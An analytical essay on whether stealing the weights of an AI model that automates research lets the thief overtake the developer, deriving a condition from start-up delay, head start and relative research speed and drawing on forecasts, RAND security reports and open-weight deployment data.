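# Can a Thief Overtake the Developer of a Stolen AI Research Model? The Symmetric Acceleration Argument

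## The argument and the people who dispute it

According to the symmetric acceleration argument, stealing an AI model that can do much of the work of improving AI cannot put the thief ahead of the developer. The developer still has the model and gets the same speed-up from it, and also has computers, staff and unreleased work of its own. Nobody has written a standard version of the argument. It appears in a few lines of an essay or in a forum reply, sometimes from people who report it only to reject it, and the wording varies.

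Suppose a company has trained an AI model, kept it unreleased, and used it to make its own research three times as fast. A rival state whose best AI is half a year behind then obtains a working copy. Over the next twelve months, the company would do three years' worth of research. The rival would do one year's worth without the copy and three with it, assuming the model is as useful to the rival as to the company. Some people think this would end the company's lead and quite possibly put the rival ahead. Others reply that the rival has gained something the company already had, and that the company will have made further progress by the time the copy is running.

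The case is hypothetical but plausible. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* lists specialised models for AI research among the internal systems most likely to attract Chinese theft. But as of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Without a documented case to study, the dispute rests on reasoning about research speed and comparisons with older technologies.

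### What the thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, stored in a large file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware and software can run the model without the developer's help. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, a cost that a thief avoids.

A thief who steals a model's weights does not necessarily get the company's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training and running models, which exist in code, in documents and in people's heads. Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he warns was hastily written, that weights alone reveal little beyond the model's architecture. He allows one exception, which is that a thief might get the methods by asking the model about them if the company trained it on its own internal documents. He also suspects that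 anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too.

Stealing most models is of limited value to a competitor who lacks the methods used to build them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay series Situational Awareness (2024) that the weights of GPT-4, without the method behind them, would not help China much. A model that automates research is different because the thief can use it to look for the methods. Observers disagree about how close such models are. According to Toner, Beers and colleagues in *When AI Builds AI*, some take AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software.

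The usual measure of a model's value here is its progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with the model than without it. At a multiplier of 3, one month with the model yields as much progress as three months without it. The multiplier measures overall progress, which also depends on things like computing power for experiments, so it is a more demanding measure than the productivity of individual programmers.

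How much AI speeds up AI research is hard to measure, even with inside access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR had extensive access to Anthropic, a leading AI company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. From this they derive a multiplier of about 1.7, so the example company's multiplier of 3 is somewhat above the best current guess. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* projects much higher multipliers for future systems, reaching 250 with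 an AI vastly better than the best human researcher at AI research and 2,000 with one much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

In this dispute, the thief overtakes the victim if it reaches a given level of AI capability first. This is a question of dates, and it is easy to confuse with how much better one side's AI is. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, confused the two in an essay on technological leads and corrected the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, enough of an edge to dominate the world). He compares two identical cars accelerating up the same ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The three seconds correspond to the time lead, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level.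 The distance corresponds to the capability gap, which is how much better the leader's AI is today. The capability gap can therefore widen while the victim's time lead stays the same.

One of Kokotajlo's refinements is relevant to stolen weights, though he was not writing about them. He argues that if most of the leader's progress comes from discoveries open to everybody, the time lead shrinks dramatically, as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. This shared source of speed brings the follower closer in time, but the follower needs something else to overtake the leader.

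### The premises

Put in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. After the theft, the victim and the thief hold the same model.
2. The victim has at least as much computing power, skill and unreleased work as the thief.
3. Both sides use the model and these resources for AI research to the same degree.
4. Research speed depends only on the things in premises 1 to 3.
5. So the order is preserved: the thief does not reach any higher level of capability before the victim does.

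On the day of the theft, the victim is already at or above the stolen model's level of capability, so the thief has no head start toward any higher level. At each level along the way, the victim has AI help as good as the thief will have when it gets there, at least as much of everything else, and the same commitment to research. The victim therefore advances from each level to the next at least as fast as the thief. It follows that the thief cannot reach any higher level first, though the two may reach it together if they are equal in everything.

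The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to dispute a premise. Two of the premises assume more than they appear to. In premise 2, "at least as much" has to cover the usefulness of everything each side knows, and a thief may have good ideas of its own that the victim lacks. In premise 4, the word "only" rules out luck, but two equally equipped teams may make the same discovery a year apart.

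### Helping the thief, closing the gap, reversing the order

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that theft helps the thief, that it closes the gap between thief and victim, and that it puts the thief ahead. Each claim depends on a different comparison, and adding details to the opening example can show how much the claims differ.

Suppose the company has done a month's work beyond the version that the rival copied, and the rival needs two months to get its copy doing useful research. After that, both progress at the same speed. The theft has helped the rival enormously, tripling the speed its research would otherwise have had and cutting its lag from six months to three. But the company still reaches every later milestone three months before the rival. The symmetric acceleration argument denies only that the theft lets the rival overtake the company, so someone can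 accept it and still agree that the theft was a disaster for the company.

Hardly anyone disputes that theft would help. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Andrew Lohn (2026) said that stealing weights, training methods or chips would lift China's domestic industry and weaken American companies' markets. The claim that theft would narrow the leader's advantage also has broad support. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the risks of competing to build human-level AI, says in a footnote that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could already deprive a leader of a substantial part of its lead. The forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that winning a race is worth less if the loser can simply steal the winner's weights, because the winner will not keep its lead for long. None of this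 bears on whether the thief ends up in front, since eliminating the lead entirely would only produce a tie.

### Who says what

The plainest statement of the argument is a reply in a forum thread. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, had argued there that people still underrate the importance of securing model weights, and that approximately nothing else matters if the leading lab cannot keep critical models away from actors who will deploy them carelessly. A commenter replied that he was overrating the problem, and that the danger comes from whoever first trains a model past some threshold, much less from a leak of a model that its developer has been using for a while. Whoever receives the leak, the commenter wrote, is "always going to be behind in multiple ways".

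The reply does not list the ways, and it depends heavily on the phrase "for a while". A rejoinder challenged that phrase by pointing out that a thief could take the weights as soon as training ends. This is a good point about the starting positions, because such an early theft removes whatever the developer would have gained from months of using the model and so brings the two sides close to level. The developer would still have its computers, staff and methods. But the argument becomes fragile, because when two sides start almost level, a small difference in speed can decide who arrives first.

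Neither side of that exchange quite answered Stein-Perlman. He worried about what careless actors would do with a dangerous model, and they can do it without overtaking the developer.

Banerjee comes closer to contradicting the argument. He imagines that OpenAI is using an unreleased model with a multiplier of 5 and that attackers steal it and speed up their own research fivefold. That, he writes, would make it "dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog" in the race to human-level AI. This is surely right if the comparison is with no theft at all. Other things being equal, the lagging country's research goes at a fifth of the developer's speed before the theft, which is too slow to overtake, and at the same speed afterwards. But OpenAI still has the same fivefold speedup, and Banerjee leaves that out of the comparison. He does consider the victim's continued use of its own technology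 when he discusses money. He assumes that a thief who sold access to a stolen model would lose out, because the victim would release its own best model and beat the thief on economies of scale. He gives no reason why scale should protect the victim's sales and not its research. There may be one, but it would have to be something other than the multiplier.

Aschenbrenner reported in 2024 that some people expect the United States to "still manage to eke out just ahead by being faster in other ways" even if secrets or weights leak, and conclude that strict security is not worth the trouble. He called this view mistaken, or at least far too risky. He worried most about the theft of automated AI researchers just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves AI at great speed. China could then start an explosion of its own even if it had been far behind, and any American lead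 "would vanish".

Aschenbrenner was less definite about who would finish first than his tone suggests. He thought China might win from a level start by building more computing capacity and proceeding with less caution, but he allowed that the United States might still come out narrowly ahead. His other objection is about the size of the lead and does not depend on who wins. He argued that a lead of one or two years leaves time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months means a breakneck race without that time. A defender of symmetric acceleration can accept this second objection in full, but cannot then infer that security hardly matters because the developer would stay ahead, which is the inference Aschenbrenner was attacking.

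Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives the version closest to the premises in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. If powerful AI comes soon, he expects security to be too weak to keep key early models from being stolen, including ones that can fully replace human experts, and to hold only once AI is very superhuman. Once the early models are stolen, the United States and China would be roughly equal except in computing power and perhaps in how well they use their AI. The time spent adapting to a stolen model would also matter, but he thinks computing power matters more than adaptation or use, because the AIs can speed up both. His argument therefore makes the lead depend mainly on who has more chips, which falls under premise 2, and he does not conclude that the developer will stay ahead.

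On that count, the public figures favour American developers. Anthropic's policy paper *2028 AI leadership* describes a substantial lead in computing power for democracies, though the company has an obvious stake in the matter. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasters call 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share, but concede that they do not have a great sense of the true figure. They also put China about four months behind on a combined index of AI benchmarks, and suspect that the index understates the gap. These figures compare countries, but the victim of a theft is one company. A state that pooled its national resources behind a stolen model might be much closer to that company than the national totals suggest.

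### What has to be checked in a particular case

Whether the two sides hold the same model depends on what the thief took, how soon the copy does useful research, and how far the victim had already moved beyond it. These facts also settle the part of premise 2 about unreleased work, since a thief may have taken the methods along with the weights. The rest of premise 2 is about computing power and skill, and testing it requires a different kind of evidence about how much each contributes to research speed once AI does much of the work.

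The assumption that both sides use the model equally can fail in either direction. A victim that stops to tighten security or test for safety slows itself down. A thief may want the model for something other than research. Lohn warns against assuming that China wants what American companies want. In his account, the Americans are racing to build the most capable system at any cost, while the Chinese are trying to reach the most users with cheap models that are good enough. A state that stole a model for hacking or military use, and gave little of its computing power to research, would not threaten the developer's lead. How much luck matters depends on how close the two sides are, so it has to come after the other checks.

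The four premises together guarantee that the developer stays ahead of the thief, but the developer can stay ahead even if one of them fails. For example, a developer with fewer computers than the thief can still reach the target first if it starts far enough ahead and the target is near enough.

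## When the order must hold, in equations

Four quantities determine how far ahead the developer has to start and how near the target has to be. The remaining time, T, is how long the developer needs to get from the stolen version's capability to the target. The head start, h, is how far the developer was past the stolen version at the time of the theft, in months of the developer's own work. The start-up delay, d, is the time from the theft until the copy does useful research for the thief. The relative speed, s, is the thief's research speed divided by the developer's at the same level of capability, so a thief with s = 2 researches twice as fast as the developer did at that level.

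### The condition for overtaking

Let A be capability, treated as a single number, and let g(A) be the speed at which the victim's capability grows at level A. The function g can have any shape as long as it stays above zero. It rises with A if better AI speeds up research, and it falls if the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than AI's ability to make them. At the same level, the thief's capability grows at speed s·g(A).

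The victim crosses a small step dA in a time of dA/g(A). Adding up the steps from the stolen version's level to the target gives the remaining time:

T = ∫ dA / g(A)

The thief crosses every one of those steps in 1/s of the victim's time, so it needs T/s months once its copy is working.

Now count months from the day of the theft. The victim has already done h of its T months of work, so it arrives at month T − h. The thief begins at month d and arrives at month d + T/s. The thief is first only if

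d + T/s < T − h

which rearranges to

T(1 − 1/s) > d + h

The right side is the thief's handicap, which is three months in the example where the company is one month past the stolen version and the thief needs two months to start. The left side is the time the thief saves over the whole distance by being faster. If s is 1 or less, the thief saves no time and never arrives first, whatever the target or the shape of g.

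This is the exact form of symmetric acceleration. The size of the progress multiplier cannot settle the dispute, because a multiplier of 3 or of 300 speeds up both sides at a given level. The multiplier is therefore part of g, which affects the result only through T.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same technique to work out when competing labs reach a target. Dividing each lab's speed by the boost its AI gives to research leaves only the research capacity the lab itself supplies, so the comparison between labs holds for any shape of boost.

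With d = 2 months and h = 1 month, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Thief's relative speed (s) | Remaining time (T) must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 33 months |
| 1.2 | 18 months |
| 1.5 | 9 months |
| 2 | 6 months |
| 3 | 4.5 months |

Suppose a thief has s = 1.5 and the target is twelve months of the victim's work beyond the stolen version. The thief needs eight months of research after its two-month delay, so it arrives at month 10, one month before the victim. If the target is only six months beyond the stolen version, the thief arrives at month 6 and the victim at month 5. If the target is three months beyond it or less, the thief can't arrive first at any speed, because the victim finishes before the thief's copy has done any work.

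### Why a short race protects the victim

A slightly faster competitor needs a long race to overtake the leader. As an illustrative length, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, supposes 18 months between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, which uses that figure, progress accelerates so much that AI reaches the halfway point in capability only at about month 15.

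Oddly, under the condition with the same d and h, a thief in this scenario who steals later starts nearer the target but is less likely to reach it first. A thief who copies the model at the start faces T = 18 and needs s above 1.2. One who copies the month 9 version needs s above 1.5. One who waits for the halfway version gets a far better model but cannot win at any speed, because only three months of the victim's work remain.

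This protection depends on d and h staying the same while T shrinks. Suppose T = 12 months and s = 1.5, so that the thief wins by a month. If all research then becomes four times as fast, T falls to three months. If d and h are still two months and one month, the thief now loses. But if they also fall to a quarter, to about two weeks and one week, every term in the condition has shrunk in proportion and the thief wins again, by about a week. Faster research therefore protects the victim only to the extent that something slow, such as installing hardware, still delays the thief. Whether the head start shrinks depends on what determines it. If it consists of a fixed number of discoveries, it takes less time to make up when research is faster. If thieves always obtain a version that is a month old, the head start stays at a month and contains four times as much progress.

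### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019) already considered whether theft speeds up along with research, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He assumed that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and claimed that leaks and successful spying would become only a bit more frequent, since the people and institutions involved would still be human. He argued that even in a soft takeoff, one AI project might get far enough ahead to take over the world, and gave this a chance of at least 30%.

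Kokotajlo's argument starts from the claim that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the rest. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years, and he thought technology projects often had leads of that size. People had objected that no single project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a toy model in which the leading project doesn't need to. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them, and each can use its own hoard plus everything published. The project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even though the others together discover more. Its advantage grows if it adds slightly more ideas to its hoard than its nearest rival does, and grows faster still if having more ideas speeds up discovery.

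*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects the mistake of treating this growing advantage in ideas as a growing lead in time. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself and discovers new ones at a rate proportional to the number it has, the leader's surplus of ideas grows while the follower stays a fixed time behind, like the second car on the motorway ramp. In the notation above, this is the case s = 1, and the thief's lag stays at d + h throughout.

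Published ideas can shrink the leader's time lead because they reach both sides on the same date. Suppose the leader has 120 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 ideas a month. The follower needs a year to match the leader's current stock. Then research, most of it public, speeds up everywhere until the follower gains 100 ideas a month. Even if the leader's secret surplus has grown to 200 ideas, the follower can now match the leader's current stock in two months, so the leader has lost five-sixths of its time lead despite having more secrets.

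Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, holding a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. He still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably have enough to dominate. Applied to a theft, his correction suggests that the thief's remaining lag will shrink if much of the later progress is public, and that the victim may win by very little.

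One reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas, regardless of how long that lead is in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". I think the reader had a point, or at least that we can't answer the question without knowing how much capability a given time lead represents.

### What a two-month lead is worth

The victim's lead in capability depends on how capability grows. If the thief stays exactly two months behind and capability doubles every two months, the victim's AI is always twice as capable as the thief's, although the absolute difference keeps doubling.

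Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising, and capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left before a date at which the formula gives infinity. While the formula holds, a thief who stays two months behind falls further behind in relative capability. When the victim has ten months left, the thief has twelve, and the victim's AI is 12/10 = 1.2 times as capable. When the victim has half a month left, the thief has two and a half, and the ratio is 5. No real system reaches infinity, so the formula must fail before that date.

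The same mathematics appears in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which is about national economies. An American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large if both grow at the same exponential rate. Under hyperbolic growth, a country that starts with output Y₀ has output Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) at time t, and the larger economy's share of the total keeps rising. Rewriting the formula in terms of the time left until output becomes infinite puts both countries on one curve, with the larger a fixed number of years ahead. The essay describes as fairly convincing the objection that countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader worked hard to discover.

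If returns diminish strongly enough, a fixed lead in time gives the victim a smaller and smaller lead in capability. For example, if capability grows as the square root of the months since the start, the victim is 1.41 times as capable as a thief two months behind it at month 4, but only 1.05 times as capable at month 20. The absolute difference in capability also shrinks.

People who expect an intelligence explosion can be right that a small lead becomes decisive but wrong about why. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", on which automated research widens any gap in capability at an accelerating pace until even a small lead becomes insurmountable. Under hyperbolic growth, the gap does widen this way. But the follower will still reach the leader's present level of AI in two months, unless the leader uses that time to stop it. The shape of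 growth affects whether a lead gives the leader power over the follower, but not whether the follower can close the lead by research alone.

Nobody knows which shape progress will take. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort yields more than enough improvement to produce the next doubling. Making AI capable of more tasks is not enough by itself, because it raises the limit on how much research is possible but doesn't supply the automated researchers needed to reach that limit. Greater efficiency supplies them by getting more work out of the available computers. But if efficiency improves while the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks eventually limit the pace of progress. The order of arrival doesn't depend on which shape is right, because the same condition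 for overtaking applies to all of them.

### If the thief's speed rises

The derivation assumes that s is constant, but a thief might start slowly, with few computers and little experience of the model, and become faster later. Its total gain is then the sum of the time it gains on each month of the victim's work. A thief with speed s does that month's work in 1/s months, so it gains 1 − 1/s months, or loses time if s is below 1. The thief arrives first if the total over all T months exceeds d + h.

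Suppose s is 0.8 for the first 6 months of the victim's work and 1.5 after that. The thief takes 7.5 months to do the first 6 months of work, so its lag grows from 3 months to 4.5. It then gains a third of a month for each month of the victim's work, so it needs 13.5 more months of that work to catch up. The remaining time must therefore exceed 19.5 months for the thief to overtake, compared with 9 months if s is 1.5 throughout.

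A thief can match the victim's speed on average over a distance and still take longer to cover it. If the thief moves at half the victim's speed for the first half of the distance and one and a half times its speed for the second half, its average s is 1, but it takes a third longer than the victim because it spends more time at the slower speed. In a real case, a forecast that the thief will have more computers by the end is therefore not enough to show that it will overtake the victim. The extra speed has to come early enough to make up the time already lost.

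### If both sides' computers keep growing

In the derivation, the victim's speed depends only on its level of capability. In practice both sides will probably add computers over time, so the thief, who reaches each level later, will have more hardware at that level than the victim had. The thief's s is then above 1 even if the two have exactly the same computers on every date.

The thief still cannot overtake the developer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country and considers the moment when the follower would draw level. Both then have equally good AI, so the boost from AI cancels, and the follower can pass only if its own research capacity at that moment is greater than the leader's. This test is more reliable than a value of s taken from different dates.

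Such a value can be misleading. Suppose both sides have equal research capacity that doubles every year, the growth rate Gan assumes. A thief that starts three months behind is about a month and a half behind after a year, and about three weeks behind after two. At the start, it moves through the stolen version's level 1.19 times as fast as the victim did, but this advantage fades as the lag closes, and the thief never overtakes the victim. Treating 1.19 as constant would wrongly predict that the thief wins any race longer than about 19 months.

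Growth in computing power makes overtaking easier for a thief with more research capacity than the victim, but a thief with equal capacity stays behind. With T = 18 months, the thief needs about 12% more research capacity than the victim on each date, whereas the constant-speed condition requires 20% more speed at each level.

### If secrets keep leaking

The derivation also assumes that the thief takes nothing more after the first theft. Further leaks would shorten its lag, but they can only bring it up to what the victim already has. Gan models this by having the follower close a fixed share of the capability gap each month, on top of its own research. In his illustrative calibration the share is 10.6%, and copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. As the gap closes there is less to copy, and once the follower draws level there is nothing. The follower can therefore pass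 the leader only if its own research advances faster than the leader does.

If the thief is faster than the victim, though, another leak can decide the outcome. The thief's computers and software are already in place, so a second copy might be running within two weeks. If that copy is a month behind the victim's current work, the handicap is a month and a half instead of three months. At s = 1.2, the thief then needs nine more months to catch up, counted from the new copy's level, instead of eighteen.

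Opinions differ on how much would leak. In 2019, Kokotajlo guessed that the rate would be slightly above today's. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects far less leakage once AIs have replaced the people who hold the secrets. No human spy could join a company staffed by AIs, the commenter argues, and a developer deeper into the intelligence explosion would be harder to attack. Forethought is less sure that anyone could prevent copying. It notes that even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how the model's performance improved when it was run with more computing power, made similar systems much easier to build. The commenter's reasoning seems sound for a late stage of automation, but the theft of a developer's best model gives little reason to think the developer has reached that stage.

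### If capability has several dimensions

The derivation also leaves out chance, which matters most when the two arrival dates are close. It also treats capability as a single number, but a thief could focus on cyberattack or weapons design and reach a given level in that field first while remaining behind in AI research. In the replies to Kokotajlo's review, one commenter argued that projects with different starting strengths would pursue different abilities and could hardly all end up in the same place.

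The condition still applies to each ability separately, with its own T and s. Suppose the victim divides its effort among ten lines of work and the thief concentrates on one of them. With s = 2 on that line and the usual three-month handicap, the thief wins if the target is more than six months of the victim's work away, even if the thief's overall research is slower. Anyone who claims that the victim will stay ahead therefore has to specify which ability they mean.

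## What the thief has and lacks after the theft

A faster thief has to overcome the start-up delay d and the head start h combined. Nobody has measured either for a stolen research model, so an estimate has to start from what the thief lacks and how long outsiders have taken to put comparable models to work.

### What comes with the weights

A company that uses its own model for AI research relies on much more than the weights. Architecture details specify how the weights fit together in a calculation. Serving software spreads that calculation over many chips and handles many requests at once. Agent tools let the model write code, launch experiments and read the results. To build a successor, the company also needs training code and data, records of failed experiments, and staff who remember why the system was built the way it was.

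| What research needs | Does it come with the weights? | How else the thief can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture details | Partly | Steal the code, or work them out from the file |
| Serving software | No | Steal it, or adapt public software |
| Agent tools | No | Steal them, or build new ones fairly cheaply |
| Training code and data | No | Steal them, or use its own |
| Records of failed experiments | No | Steal the documents, or repeat the experiments |
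| Staff who know the system | No | Hire them, or let its own staff learn by using the model |

The forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* discusses how much a thief could learn from the weights file alone. One reply points out that the file at least lists the model's arrays of numbers and their sizes, probably with helpful names. Another estimates that rebuilding the rest could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas went into the design. It adds that getting Gemma, an openly released Google model, to work properly took a fair amount of effort even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. But it also calls the scenario unrealistic, because a thief who can take the weights can probably take important parts of the code too.

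Thieves can also steal documents and data without stealing the weights. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that intrusions and insiders could give Chinese companies algorithmic secrets and training datasets. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from an advocacy think tank, reports that Ding boasted of his experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

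Records of failed experiments may be more valuable than they seem. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that the Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of its V3 model's final training run at $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and test runs, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The hardware served other purposes too, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the final run costs little compared with the research needed to design it. A thief with only the weights has the result of the final run and will have to repeat some of the failed experiments before it can improve the model.

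### How soon the copy can do useful research

The best evidence on d comes from open-weight releases, which give everybody the weights of a model they didn't build. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) measured how well it ran from the first day. On Nvidia chips, two widely used open-source serving programs worked immediately. On AMD's MI355X chips, each user got only one or two tokens (word fragments) a second, too slow to be usable. AMD's engineers raised the throughput more than a hundredfold in about a month.

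A model that runs on the first day still runs inefficiently. On Nvidia's B200 chips, software changes alone raised V4's output per megawatt by a factor of about 1.7 in six weeks, so an operator using the first day's software had the equivalent of about 60% of its chips. The gap can be larger. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that an outside team nearly matched the throughput of DeepSeek's own serving system for V3, with up to five times the output of a plain setup on the same 96 chips. The team did this more than four months after V3's release, using tools that DeepSeek had published. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) reports that another outside team cut the open-weight model GLM-5.2's time per token from nearly 40 milliseconds to 17.

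Some failures are hard to notice. Nvidia's own serving program contained code written for models of a different size from the full version of V4. For more than a week, the program's default settings ran V4 without crashing but corrupted its internal calculations, making its output invalid. A thief with nothing to compare its copy against might conclude that the stolen model was weak.

Running a stolen model on unfamiliar chips can add months of delay. Huawei said that its newest chips could run DeepSeek's V4 within hours of the release, as Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post, whereas TrendForce notes that chips other than Nvidia's had typically lagged by months. But DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for Huawei's chips beforehand, according to a Chinese state-linked account cited in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account*.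 A thief running an American model on Chinese chips would have to start that work after the theft and do it without the developer's help.

The stolen model can shorten this work, since a research-automating model is good at writing and debugging such software. It has to be running first, though the thief's older models can help until then. The stolen model is useful even when it runs slowly. At one or two tokens a second, the speed AMD's chips reached at first, a single session produces roughly 90,000 to 170,000 tokens a day, about as much text as a novel. But AI can't make chips arrive sooner or recover an experimental result that exists only in the victim's records.

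Some of the methods might be recoverable from the stolen model if, as Banerjee suggested, the victim trained it on internal documents, but a thief would be unwise to count on this. A reader of the post doubted that the methods would be in the training data, and developers can also keep them out. The RAND framework includes controls on using secret methods as training data at the second of its five security levels.

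Open releases suggest rough values for the delay d. One to four weeks seems plausible if the thief has the serving code and familiar chips. Without the code, or on chips not yet set up for the model, one to four months is more likely. If the thief has only the weights file and the architecture is novel, it could take much longer. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* says China could "immediately" use stolen weights to automate AI research, which is close to right only in the first case. Even then, the copy will probably run less efficiently than the victim's for some time, which lowers the thief's relative speed s after the delay ends.

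A stolen copy helps a thief catch up only if it is running before the thief could have built an equally good model. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, expected China to be about six months behind the best unreleased American models before a theft. A thief in that position would have little reason to steal the model if getting it running took more than six months.

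### How far ahead the victim still is

The victim's head start, h, consists of any training it has done since the stolen version and any research that has not yet gone into a model, such as a better training method it plans to use in the successor. h is larger if the thief takes a model that has been on sale for months than if the thief takes the newest internal version, for which it is small.

In *AI 2027*, China steals a model called Agent-2 from a fictional American company. The company trains Agent-2 almost continuously and updates its weights every day. A month after the theft, China's copy is a month of training behind the company's current version, though it still works as well as it did when it was stolen.

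The delay d already covers the victim's progress after the theft, so including that progress in h would count this staleness twice. Continuous training still matters, because much of the model's future value lies in the process that keeps improving it. To continue the training, a thief needs the tasks, the data and the methods for scoring the model's attempts, none of which are in the weights.

If the thief takes the newest version along with fresh research secrets, h might be a couple of weeks. Without the secrets, one to three months seems reasonable, because new methods take time to reach a finished model. These are guesses, but the circumstances of the theft matter a lot. If d and h are two weeks each, a thief with s = 1.2 wins only if the race lasts longer than six months of the victim's work. If d is four months and h is three, the race must last longer than 42 months.

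### Why methods are harder to contain than weights

Much therefore depends on whether the thief has the victim's methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. Their report is based on a literature review and the judgements of 20 experts. Most of the experts rated human sources and weak internal procedures as serious risks, whatever the attacker's resources.

A company can't keep its methods in one place the way it can keep its weights on a few guarded servers. Some of the most valuable methods are also the easiest to pass on. Participants in RAND's workshop thought even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

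Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees of the leading American company have broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce secrets from memory. He describes a theft of one kilobyte of important text a month as around a million times smaller than a theft of two terabytes of weights, but on those figures it is two billion times smaller.

The RAND framework's main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each person and system access to only part of the secrets. At the fourth of its five levels, no single spy should be able to collect them all. The highest level might require researchers to live on site. Any harm these measures do to the victim's research needs a separate check.

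The report also measures the value of methods in computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a four-month lead in methods is equivalent to having 1.4 times as much computing power, a one-year lead to 2.8 times, and a two-year lead to 8 times. The computing power used to train leading models was also growing about fivefold a year, so together the two gains were equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in computing power each year.

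These figures cover all progress in methods, including published research, so one company's secrets are worth less than the full amount. But the figures come from a period before AI did much of the research. If methods improved three times as fast, a year of progress would be equivalent to about 23 times the computing power. Aschenbrenner expected American secrets to be worth 10 to 100 times the computing power by the time of human-level AI. At the rate of progress he assumed, that is a two-to-four-year lead over China in methods, much longer than recent comparisons of models suggest.

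A thief can use stolen weights at once, and can use stolen methods to build one model after another. The RAND report stresses that methods are useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineers. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely take secrets from American companies, but the secrets are of little use because Russia has no major AI project. The difference between stealing weights and stealing methods is smaller if the stolen model can automate research, but the model still needs chips to test new methods on.

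### Repeated theft and copying through outputs

A thief could try to avoid most of this work by stealing each new version. Suppose it takes a copy every three months, each copy is two weeks old, and the thief needs two weeks to get it running. The thief is one month behind the victim when a new copy starts working, and the gap grows to four months by the time the next copy is ready. In general, a thief that does no research of its own is behind by at least the interval between thefts just before each new copy comes into use.

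More frequent theft shortens the thief's lag but, like any other leak from the victim, can't put the thief ahead. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. Even if he was right, a thief who only copied would be a day behind, plus the time it took to use what it had copied.

A thief that combines repeated theft with original research has to repeat its own training after each new theft or give up the gains. Training the stolen copy further produces a different model from the victim's next version. When the thief steals that version, it can apply its own methods again, but it can't simply add the old training to the new weights.

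Copying a model through its outputs leaves the copier similarly dependent on the leader, but with a much less complete copy. The copier asks the model questions through its public interface and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that the copier never sees the weights or the source code. There is also no evidence that these companies obtained Claude's full private reasoning or its probabilities for each token, which would have been better training material.

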